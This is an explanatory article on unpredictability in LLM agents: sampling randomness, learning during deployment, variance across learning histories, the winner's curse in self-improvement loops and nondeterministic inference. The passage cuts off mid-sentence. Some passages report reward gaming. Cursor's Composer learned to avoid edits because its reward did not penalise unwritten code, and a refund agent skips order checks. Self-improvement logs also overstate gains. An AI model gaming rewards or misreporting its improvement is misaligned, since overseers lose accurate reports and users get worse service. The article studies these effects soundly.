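# Unpredictability in LLM agents: random token sampling and learning during deployment

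## Token sampling, agents and learning during deployment

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent combines a model with software that uses the model's output to do things such as look up an order, run code or send an email, then returns the result as more text for the model to continue. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search documents. Operators often find that the same request leads to different actions on different days. Two separate things inside the agent can cause this. The model picks its words partly at random, and the agent may have changed since the last request because it saved something from its earlier work.

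Suppose an online shop uses an LLM agent to handle refunds. On Monday a customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the agent refunds it. On Thursday another customer sends the same complaint about the same kettle model, and the agent hands him over to a human. The agent may not have changed at all, and random token sampling may have produced a different response. Or the agent may have stored a note after a dispute went badly on Wednesday, "escalate refund requests for damaged kitchenware", which became part of its input on Thursday. Nobody can tell which happened from the two replies alone. Asking again may well produce the refund if sampling caused the difference, but if the note did, the agent will probably keep handing customers with broken kettles over to a human until someone deletes the note.

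### How the model picks a token

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, also uses a refund agent as its example, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

The model computes a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. Each token $i$ has its own learned list, $w_i$, and an offset, $b_i$, and its score is $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. In the toy example, $h$ is (1.0, 0.5) and the vocabulary has only four tokens, each naming an action. The token `lookup_order` has the list (2.0, 1.0) and no offset, so it scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`. (A real model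 would split these names into several tokens, but the argument is the same.) The calculation involves no randomness, so the same text, weights and arithmetic give the same scores.

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is 1, the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so `lookup_order` gets a probability of 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores before the exponential is applied, and a higher one narrows those gaps.

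| Temperature | `lookup_order` | `escalate_case` | `ask_clarify` | `deny_request` | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.68 |

The probabilities are from Hydari and Iqbal. The last column is calculated from them as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities in the row. At temperature 0.5, the agent usually looks up the order first, but about one in four pairs of runs would still begin with different actions.

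Token sampling is the random choice of a token according to these probabilities. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range and picks the option whose segment contains it. At temperature 1, `lookup_order` covers the line from 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` covers it from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, the same draw falls well within the segment for `lookup_order`.

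Two common settings shorten the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them to sum to one. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first three actions remain (their probabilities total 0.981) and `deny_request` is removed, so a flat denial that would have occurred in about one run in fifty cannot happen at this step. As the temperature approaches zero, the model in effect always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. A hosted model's output can still vary a little at that setting.

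The random number generator is a deterministic program. Its starting value, the seed, fixes the whole sequence of draws. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, on an ordinary processor, gives both the same seed and samples 40 tokens from each at temperature 0.8. In a matching software environment, both copies should write the same 40 tokens. As with a computer simulation, someone who knows the seed and controls everything else that affects the output can repeat the sampling exactly. Customers of a hosted model rarely have that control. Some commercial services offer a seed setting, but they may promise only to try to repeat the output, because the underlying system can change.

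Some recent models also no longer let developers adjust the sampling settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, as Opus 4.7 already did. Developers who build on these models cannot turn down the randomness, so they have to measure it instead.

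### The agent loop

A different token usually changes only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on the tokens it draws. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent's work as a loop. In each pass, the software assembles a context (the text that the model will continue) from standing instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message and a list of tools. The model writes an output, which the software parses into an action, such as a call to `lookup_order` for order A173. The order database returns the order record as an observation. The software adds the record to the agent's state, and the next pass begins from this new state.

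The model deliberately samples at random only when it writes its output, but the rest of the loop can magnify the effect. One different token changes the context for every later token in that output. The output may then parse into a different action, which brings back a different observation. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries are nearly the same as text but return different customers. The chance of a different action also grows with the number of steps. If an agent faced ten choices in a row, each with the probabilities in the temperature 0.5 row above, it would take the most likely action all ten times in only about a quarter of its runs ($0.869^{10} \approx 0.25$). Some of these differences do no harm. An agent that asks a clarifying question first may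 look up the order next and pay the same refund, and a difference in wording alone doesn't change the refund.

The agent state is everything on the agent's side that shapes its next step: the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), the instructions, memory, skills, tools and the conversation so far. Hydari and Iqbal also count the outside world, such as the order database, as part of the state, but it is better to keep the world separate when distinguishing chance from learning. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. Any agent's state changes during a task, if only because the conversation grows. A frozen agent discards these changes when the task ends and starts the next task from the same state.

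### How a deployed agent learns

An agent that learns keeps something. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as an update rule. If $\Pi_j$ is the agent before task $j$, then

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \text{trajectory}_j, \text{feedback}_j)$$

For a frozen agent, $\Pi_{j+1} = \Pi_j$. Their definition of a self-evolving agent requires both a lasting change from experience and some capacity to explore or to start learning on its own. That last condition fits poorly with many commercial agents, for which engineers set the schedule and a human may approve the result. The broader term "learning during deployment" covers any lasting change to an agent caused by its use. A stored lesson is a memory item, skill or instruction that the agent has saved and will use in later tasks.

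A stored lesson affects the agent's choice by changing the action scores, as everything else in the context does. Suppose the note about damaged kitchenware raises the score of `escalate_case` from 1.35 to 3.0 (a figure invented for illustration) and leaves the other three scores unchanged. At temperature 1, the chance of escalation rises from 0.20 to 0.57. Lowering the temperature to near zero removes the randomness of sampling but not the effect of the lesson. Without the note the agent always looks up the order, and with it the agent always escalates.

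Surveys mostly agree on which parts of an agent can retain such changes. Gao and colleagues list the model, its context (prompt and memory), the tools and the architecture. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists the model, memory, tools and workflow. For products, a convenient division is memory, skills and tools, instructions or workflow, and weights.

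Memory is the simplest of these. The agent writes notes while it works, and the software puts the relevant ones into later contexts. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that keep raw trajectories, systems that correct and comment on them, and systems that condense many trajectories into general rules. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives an example of the last kind that is close to the kettle case. A support agent that has handled hundreds of returns might condense them into a rule that anyone whose goods arrived damaged within the past seven days gets an express replacement. Du considers this condensing fragile and hard to validate, and warns that one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

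Anthropic sells a version of this, described in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. The notes are files that several agents can share, and a log records which agent and session each one came from, so that developers can roll changes back. The retailer Rakuten credits the feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but that is one customer's figure in a vendor's announcement, which doesn't include how much the error rate varied before. In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and reorganises the memory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers can let it change the memory automatically or review the changes first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

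Skills are files with instructions or code for a kind of task, which the agent can load when the task comes up. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates skills from its own experience and revises them as it uses them. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a similar process at the software company Warp, in which one skill holds the knowledge for the job and a second uses human feedback to refine the agent's work in a loop.

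An agent's standing instructions can change too. Decagon sells customer-service agents that follow written procedures in ordinary language. *Introducing Duet Autopilot* (Jiang, 2026) describes how the company's Autopilot looks for conversations that went badly, drafts a change to the procedures, and tests the draft on the original conversation and several hundred others. A human has to approve the change before it reaches customers. *Autopilot in production* (Jiang, 2026) reports that 85% of accepted changes were still represented in the agent 30 days later. That figure measures only whether changes last, so it would also include bad rules that nobody noticed.

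Learning during deployment can change a model's weights. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns users' reactions into a reward, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the updated model. This cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

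*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of how common each of these is, though it predates dreaming and Autopilot. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams, 14 used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, five used some supervised fine-tuning and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said that redoing the tuning whenever the underlying model changes is expensive. Among the surveyed systems, 79% used prompts written by hand, often with a model's help, and 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. The sample leans towards the researchers' own networks. Salesforce, which sells its own agents, still describes enterprise agents in 2026 as often deployed like static applications.

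Many agents in business use probably still learn little or nothing during deployment, and humans make the changes. Among those that do learn, memory and skill files are likely the most common methods, since a developer can turn them on without owning a model. Some customer service agents now have their instructions edited automatically, with an approval step. Frequently retraining the weights suits the few companies that have their own model and a lot of traffic to train it on.

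### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call an agent unpredictable may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

People who call an agent unpredictable may mean that its reruns differ. When the agent is reset to exactly the same state and given the same task twenty times, it refunds the kettle in fifteen runs and escalates in five. A frozen agent, which does not learn, can vary in this way, so rerunning it reveals nothing about learning.

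They may mean that the agent changes over time, so that its usual behaviour in June differs from its usual behaviour in March. Jackson and colleagues found such a change in Composer, which had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because the reward did not penalise it for code it never wrote. The share of responses containing edits was falling until the team noticed and changed the reward. Such a drift would show up in the average over many users even if every response came from greedy decoding.

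People who call agents unpredictable may also mean that copies of the same agent differ. For example, if a kettle shop and a shoe shop install the same refund agent, after three months of different customers the two copies could hold different notes and handle the same complaint differently. Salesforce tells a similar story, in which one agent pulls ahead only because it learned faster from its users. Each copy might behave consistently from one rerun to the next, but someone who knows the product and not the copy's history still could not predict what it will do.

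Copies of the agent can learn different lessons even if they serve the same customers. Suppose one copy happens to sample `escalate_case`, the case ends well, and the copy stores escalation as a lesson. That random draw then affects many customers instead of one. A second copy that draws a different action stores something else.

### Causes outside the agent

Much of the variation in agents' behavior that looks like chance or learning has outside causes. Hydari and Iqbal's typology of variation covers most of these causes, and they suggest ways to keep many of them constant.

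| Cause | What happens in the refund case | How to hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Different input | The second customer words the complaint differently or has a longer refund record | Replay the identical message and account |
| Live data | The order record or stock level changes between the two runs | Save the tool results and replay them |
| Changed or failing tools | The refund tool times out, or someone removes it from the list | Fix the tool list and log every error |
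| Changed context | Someone edits the refund policy, or the search step retrieves another page of it | Save the exact text that went to the model |
| Changed surrounding software | A new rule blocks refunds over a certain sum, or a retry takes another path | Fix the software version |
| Changed model or servers | The provider replaces the model behind a name, or runs it differently | Use a fixed version if there is one, and repeat a standard set of tests |

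The change in the last row is the hardest for a customer to see. OpenAI's name `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new one in August, October and November 2026. A model can also change under a name that looks fixed. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault in how both models took in images, kept the names, and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. A refund agent that judges photographs of broken goods could have started deciding differently that day, even with no change in its token sampling or in what it had learned. OpenAI announced all of these changes, but they would be silent updates to a shop that does not read the changelog. Updates that a customer chooses can also cause trouble. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break an agent built around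 an older one, and that some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

The boundary between an agent and its environment depends partly on the observer. When Cursor releases a new Composer, the company sees an agent that has learned from its own use. A programmer whose few sessions were a tiny part of the training data sees a tool whose behavior changed within a few hours, and cannot distinguish this from any other model change by the provider.

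## Theory: how chance in one run becomes a lasting change

When an agent stores what happened in one task, a single random draw can affect every task that follows. Basic probability shows how this happens and how much of the variation between agents such draws can cause.

### The agent as a state machine

A state machine is a system whose next state depends only on its present state and on what happens to it now. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent loop this way. At step $t$ the agent is in state $S_t$. The model writes an output $Y_t$, the outside world returns an observation $O_t$, and the software computes the next state:

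$$Y_t \sim P(\cdot \mid S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = U(S_t, Y_t, O_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw, and $P(\cdot \mid S_t)$ is the probability of each possible output given the current state. The update $U$ is often simple bookkeeping, such as adding an order record to the conversation. If the model writes a note for later, that note is also a sampled output.

Frozen agents and learning agents follow the same two equations within a task, but they differ in what happens between tasks. A frozen agent starts every task from the same state. If the same kettle complaint arrives as task 3 and again as task 300, the possible outcomes have the same probabilities both times, and the result on task 3 doesn't affect the result on task 300.

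A learning agent is like a die that someone reweights after each roll, depending on the number that came up. Its state before task 300 depends on the trajectories of the first 299 tasks, which depended on random draws, so the probabilities on task 300 are also a result of chance. The rule that turns a state into probabilities stays the same. Someone who could read the whole state would therefore not need to know the history, but a customer sees only the replies.

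The changes can also build on one another. Du describes memory as a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes down, and what it has written shapes its later decisions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that edit their own prompts and tools: each edit changes the agent that will propose the next one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides the update between a mechanism that proposes changes and a second that then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines them. A chance event can lead to a proposal, but the agent stays the same if the second mechanism stops it.

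### Splitting the variance of a score

Imagine many copies of the refund agent that start in the same state. Each copy goes through its own learning history. Testers then freeze the resulting agents and score each one on the same fixed set of tasks. Let $\Pi$ be one of these agents and $X$ its score on a single test. Its true quality, $m(\Pi)$, is the average score it would get over endless reruns, and $\mu$ is the average of $m(\Pi)$ over all possible learning histories. The distance between one score and the overall average has two parts:

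$$X - \mu = \big(X - m(\Pi)\big) + \big(m(\Pi) - \mu\big)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance on the left. On the right it gives the average of each squared part, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because for any given agent $X - m(\Pi)$ averages to zero by the definition of $m$. What remains is the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid \Pi)\big]}_{\sigma^2} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(m(\Pi)\big)}_{\tau^2}$$

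*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies this law to agents that revise their own prompts, skills and memories. The rerun variance, $\sigma^2$, measures how much one fixed agent's score varies from test to test. The history variance, $\tau^2$, measures how much the agents' true quality varies between learning histories. A frozen agent has only one possible $\Pi$, so its $\tau^2$ is zero.

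If testers average $M$ scores for each agent, the variance of that average is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M$. Testing the same agent more times shrinks the rerun term, $\sigma^2/M$, but not the history term, $\tau^2$. More tests are therefore enough to compare a saved agent with its predecessor, where only $\sigma^2$ adds noise. Comparing two ways of learning also takes more learning histories, because $\tau^2$ adds noise too.

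The fixed set of tasks matters because if each agent faced a new set of complaints, some sets would be harder than others, and this would add to the spread. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same law to separate noise in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions.

Both variances measure spread around an average, so they don't measure the mean shift, which is the average change in behaviour that learning produces. If every copy of the refund agent learned to escalate every broken kettle, the copies would agree perfectly and $\tau^2$ would be zero, even though customers would all be getting a different response from before. To measure the mean shift, testers have to compare the agents after learning with the original agent.

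### A shortcut found by chance

Suppose the refund agent handles 20 tasks and, on each one, has a 0.1 probability of paying the refund by chance without looking up the order. A frozen agent takes this shortcut 20 × 0.1 = 2 times on average, with a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8.

Now let the agent store the shortcut the first time it uses it, and apply it with probability 0.8 on every later task. Call the task of first use $F$. The probability that $F$ equals $f$ is $0.1 \times 0.9^{f-1}$, and the agent never finds the shortcut in 20 tasks with probability $0.9^{20} = 0.122$. If it finds the shortcut on task $f$, it has used it once and has $20 - f$ tasks left, so the expected number of uses is

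$$g(f) = 1 + 0.8\,(20 - f)$$

For an agent that never finds it, $g$ is zero.

The mean needs the average number of tasks left after the discovery. Task $k+1$ comes after the discovery if $F$ is at most $k$, which has probability $1 - 0.9^k$. Adding this up for $k$ from 1 to 19 gives 11.22. The mean is therefore

$$0.878 + 0.8 \times 11.22 = 9.9$$

where 0.878 is the chance of finding the shortcut at all, and so of the first use.

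The variance has two parts. After the discovery, each remaining task is a separate draw with variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so later sampling contributes 11.22 × 0.16 = 1.8. The timing of the discovery contributes the variance of $g(F)$:

$$\sum_{f=1}^{20} 0.1 \times 0.9^{f-1}\, g(f)^2 \;-\; 9.85^2 = 125.6 - 97.0 = 28.6$$

The total variance is 30.4, about 17 times that of the frozen agent. An agent that finds the shortcut on task 1 uses it about 16 times, and one that finds it on task 15 uses it about 5 times.

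Token sampling caused all of this variance, since the copies faced identical tasks and differed only in their random draws. But 28.6 of the 30.4 comes from draws that were finished before the note began to affect behavior, and rerunning a saved copy would not show that part. The two sources of unpredictability therefore have to be separated by how they affect the current task, not by what first caused them. Rerun variance affects it through the current draws, while history variance affects it through the stored state, whether the lesson was stored because of a random draw, an unusual customer or a different order of tasks.

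The figure of 28.6 describes uses that build up during learning, whereas the history variance $\tau^2$, in the strict sense, describes how the agents differ after learning. Suppose testers freeze each copy after its learning history and give it 20 new tasks. Copies that hold the shortcut use it 16 times on average, and the other copies use it twice on average. If a share $q$ of the copies holds the shortcut, the mean number of uses is $2 + 14q$ and the history variance is $14^2 q(1-q)$.

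| Tasks in the learning history | Copies that hold the shortcut | Mean uses in the test | Rerun variance σ² | History variance τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 52% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 48.9 |
| 20 | 88% | 14.3 | 3.0 | 20.9 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 16.0 | 3.2 | 0.005 |

After seven tasks, about half the copies have found the shortcut, and the copies differ most. After 100 tasks, nearly all of them have found it, so the history variance has almost disappeared and the mean shift is at its largest. A company that only compared its copies with one another at that point would see close agreement and could miss that they had stopped looking up orders.

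### When copies stay apart

The copies in the table converge because each one can still find the shortcut later, but real agents may lose that chance. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025), a theoretical paper on memory in changing environments, calls this path dependence: an agent's earlier actions and choices about what to keep in memory affect what it can observe and revise later. An agent that always waits has no evidence about what acting would have done. A refund agent with a note to escalate kettle complaints stops seeing how refunds for kettles turn out, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct the note.

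Memory can also strengthen an error. Many agents store past episodes with a grade for how well each one went, and in deployment the grade often comes from a language model because nobody has checked the answer. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a memory in which the chance of retrieving an episode is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the stored grade and $T$ works like the temperature in token sampling. If the memory holds nine right episodes graded 1 and one wrong episode, and $T$ is 0.5, the agent retrieves the wrong episode 1.5% of the time when it is correctly graded 0, and 10% of the time when it is mistakenly graded 1. Retrieving by similarity alone would remove this effect, but the agent may still trust the wrong episode more because of the high grade attached to it.

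Ordinary random errors tend to average out over many tasks, but an error that makes its own reuse more likely does not. Removing such an error later may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a stored rule leaves behind the trajectories the agent produced under its influence, and any further rules the agent derived from them.

### Why the highest score is partly luck

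Many learning agents write several candidate instructions or skills, score each on a set of tasks, and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus some luck, so this method favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. The winning score therefore tends to overestimate the candidate's true quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out its size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise in their scores. If both follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

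$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

and the lead itself averages $\kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$, where $\kappa_K$ is how far the best of $K$ random draws tends to lie above the average. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose the refund agent gets about 80% of complaints right and tests each candidate instruction on 16 complaints. Chance then gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 16}$, or 10 percentage points. If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, on average only a fifth of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate reflects a better instruction.

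| Candidates | Complaints per test | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 11.5 points | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 19.8 points | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 5.8 points | 4.6 | 1.2 |

Writing more candidates finds a slightly better one, but the winner's measured lead grows more from luck than from quality. Testing on more complaints produces a smaller lead, most of which reflects a real difference in quality.

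Selection can make an agent steadily worse while its scores appear to rise. For example, if a candidate instruction is truly 10 points worse than the current one, and the comparison has 10 points of noise, the candidate will look better about 16% of the time. When it does, it appears about 5 points better on average. An agent that keeps receiving such candidates, tests each on fresh tasks, and adopts those that look better loses 1.6 points per round on average, although its log records every adopted change as a gain.

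Hu and Tang tested the theory on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. They checked the results on 600 held-out tasks, which the models had not used for selection. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the setting. The final reported score exceeded accuracy on the held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 tasks, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 that the theory predicted, but the prediction was off by several points on individual kinds of task.

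Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. They re-evaluated every version from eight runs of each of two self-improvement methods. Scores recorded during learning had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. Differences between runs also grew from round to round, as the theory predicts for copies that start identical and keep different lucky candidates.

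An instruction that scores well by luck can also block later improvements, because better candidates have to beat its inflated score. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary candidate would occasionally score around 80% by luck, and the run then stalled within four rounds. When they averaged 16 attempts per task instead of one, these lucky scores mostly disappeared and the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with such blocking, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

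An agent without a formal test can have the same problem. If it saves a lesson whenever a task ends well, it is choosing lessons based on a single noisy result.

### What fixing the seed achieves

When the seed is fixed and everything else is equal, the output is a deterministic function rather than a random draw. Hydari and Iqbal write it as $Y_t = D(S_t, R_t)$, where $R_t$ is the internal state of the random number generator.

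To replay an incident involving a learning agent, engineers need the random seed, the agent's notes, skills and weights as they stood just before the task, and the tool results that came back during it. If they have only the current memory, they will be replaying the old random draws through a different agent. On large systems, small numerical differences can also break a replay because the network can amplify them into different text (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*).

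Even when the seed is known, someone has to run the agent on a new message to find out what it will do. In the refund example, a draw of 0.70 led the agent to escalate the case at temperature 1. A differently worded complaint might shift the probabilities so that `lookup_order` covers the line up to 0.72, and with the same draw the agent would then look up the order. If the new message also leads the model to write one extra token early on, every later choice uses a different number from the sequence.

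Fixing the seed picks out one whole learning history from the many that were possible. One seed might lead the agent to the shortcut on task 3 and another on task 17. A team that always uses the first seed will see the discovery on task 3 every time, provided everything else stays the same, but this doesn't make task 3 typical. The history variance remains across the untried seeds. Wang calls seed-fixing brittle because it works only on the exact same model, and a learning agent may not stay the same model, or keep the same context, for long.

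Unlike fixing the seed, lowering the temperature changes the token probabilities, so an agent tested at the lower temperature behaves differently from one run at the original temperature.

### What only experiment can settle

The theory predicts that reruns of one saved agent will show only rerun variance, however much the agent has learned. It also predicts that identical copies will start to differ once they store different things, and that scores used for selection will tend to fall on a retest, especially if the original test was small. It can't supply the numbers that go into the calculation. The shortcut example assumed that the agent would store its discovery and then use it 80% of the time. Whether a real agent stores a lesson from a chance event and then follows it depends on the model.

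In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured this for 11 models. The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with two tools for the same job. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool was clearly more reliable. A model read a scripted run in which an agent picked one of the tools and succeeded or failed by chance, then wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

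After the better tool had failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases when the lesson was in memory and 0.4% when an irrelevant note was there instead. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched, while Qwen 3.8 Max switched 39% of the time. The effect was about four times as large when the log contained no statement that failures were independent of one another. In those cases, a fault in the tool was a reasonable explanation for the failure, so not every switch was a clear mistake.

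A lucky success with the worse tool made almost no difference. The models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The shortcut example depends on one lucky success being enough to change later behaviour. But Nakayashiki's models had a long record showing which tool was better, whereas an agent that has just found a new shortcut has only one success as evidence.

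## Experiments that rerun an agent that does not learn

Rerun variance is easier to measure than history variance because testers need only one agent. They reset it to the same state before every run, so differences between results come from chance or from something outside the agent. In the simplest experiment, testers send one prompt to one model many times, without tools.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

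In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

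At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the scores themselves must have differed between runs. They differed because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 20, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,020, then 1,024, which rounds to 1,020, and adding the last 4 gives 1,020 again. Adding the numbers in pairs gives 1,020 and 8, and their sum of 1,028 rounds to 1,030.

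This alone doesn't explain why the scores vary, because a program could add the numbers in the same order every time. For the operations that a language model uses to produce text, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers point out that one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives exactly the same result each time.

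The order of addition changes with the number of other requests. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processor units and four numbers to add for each request. If a request arrives alone, the software gives two numbers to each unit so that both are used, then adds the two partial sums. If four requests arrive together, each unit takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would produce 1,030 if it arrived alone and 1,020 if it arrived with three others.

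A user cannot see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. The rounding usually does not change the text, because the gap between the two most likely tokens is much larger than the error. When those tokens are almost tied, the error can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different context.

### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels (small programs that each run one operation on the graphics processor) for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, which is good evidence that batch size had caused the variation.

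Using a fixed order is slower because no single order is fastest for both small and large batches. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved version of one kernel.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, then built batch-invariant kernels into it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of 50 trials each. In normal mode, one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode each prompt produced the same output in every trial. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes token sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. Deterministic mode slowed SGLang by 34% on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing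 results.

Later measurements of how much repeatability slows text generation vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and it produced 56% fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. In one of their tests, a single generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, and 32.6 with their own method, which fills each batch with dummy requests to a standard size so that the fast ordinary kernels always add in the same order. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an extra delay of about 1.8% for its developers' system. The hardware and workloads differ, and most of these teams were promoting their own systems, so the slowdown for a given company is hard to predict without a test.

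The deterministic modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' scores bit by bit in four deterministic configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse calculations saved from an earlier request, and either can change the order of addition. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, but it means the software can't guarantee that a rerun will give the same output. Qin and colleagues built an engine that matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode at generating text but slower than both programs' normal modes.

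### Sixty thousand attempts to fix bugs

For an agent, a small difference in wording can lead to a different tool call. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check the agent's repair. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. These were the researchers' own simple nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each of the six resulting agents on all 500 tasks ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

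Across an agent's ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and temperature. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points after running each agent once, but two runs of the same agent can differ by that much.

A little probability shows where the spread comes from. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the tasks are independent, the variance of its score on $N$ tasks is

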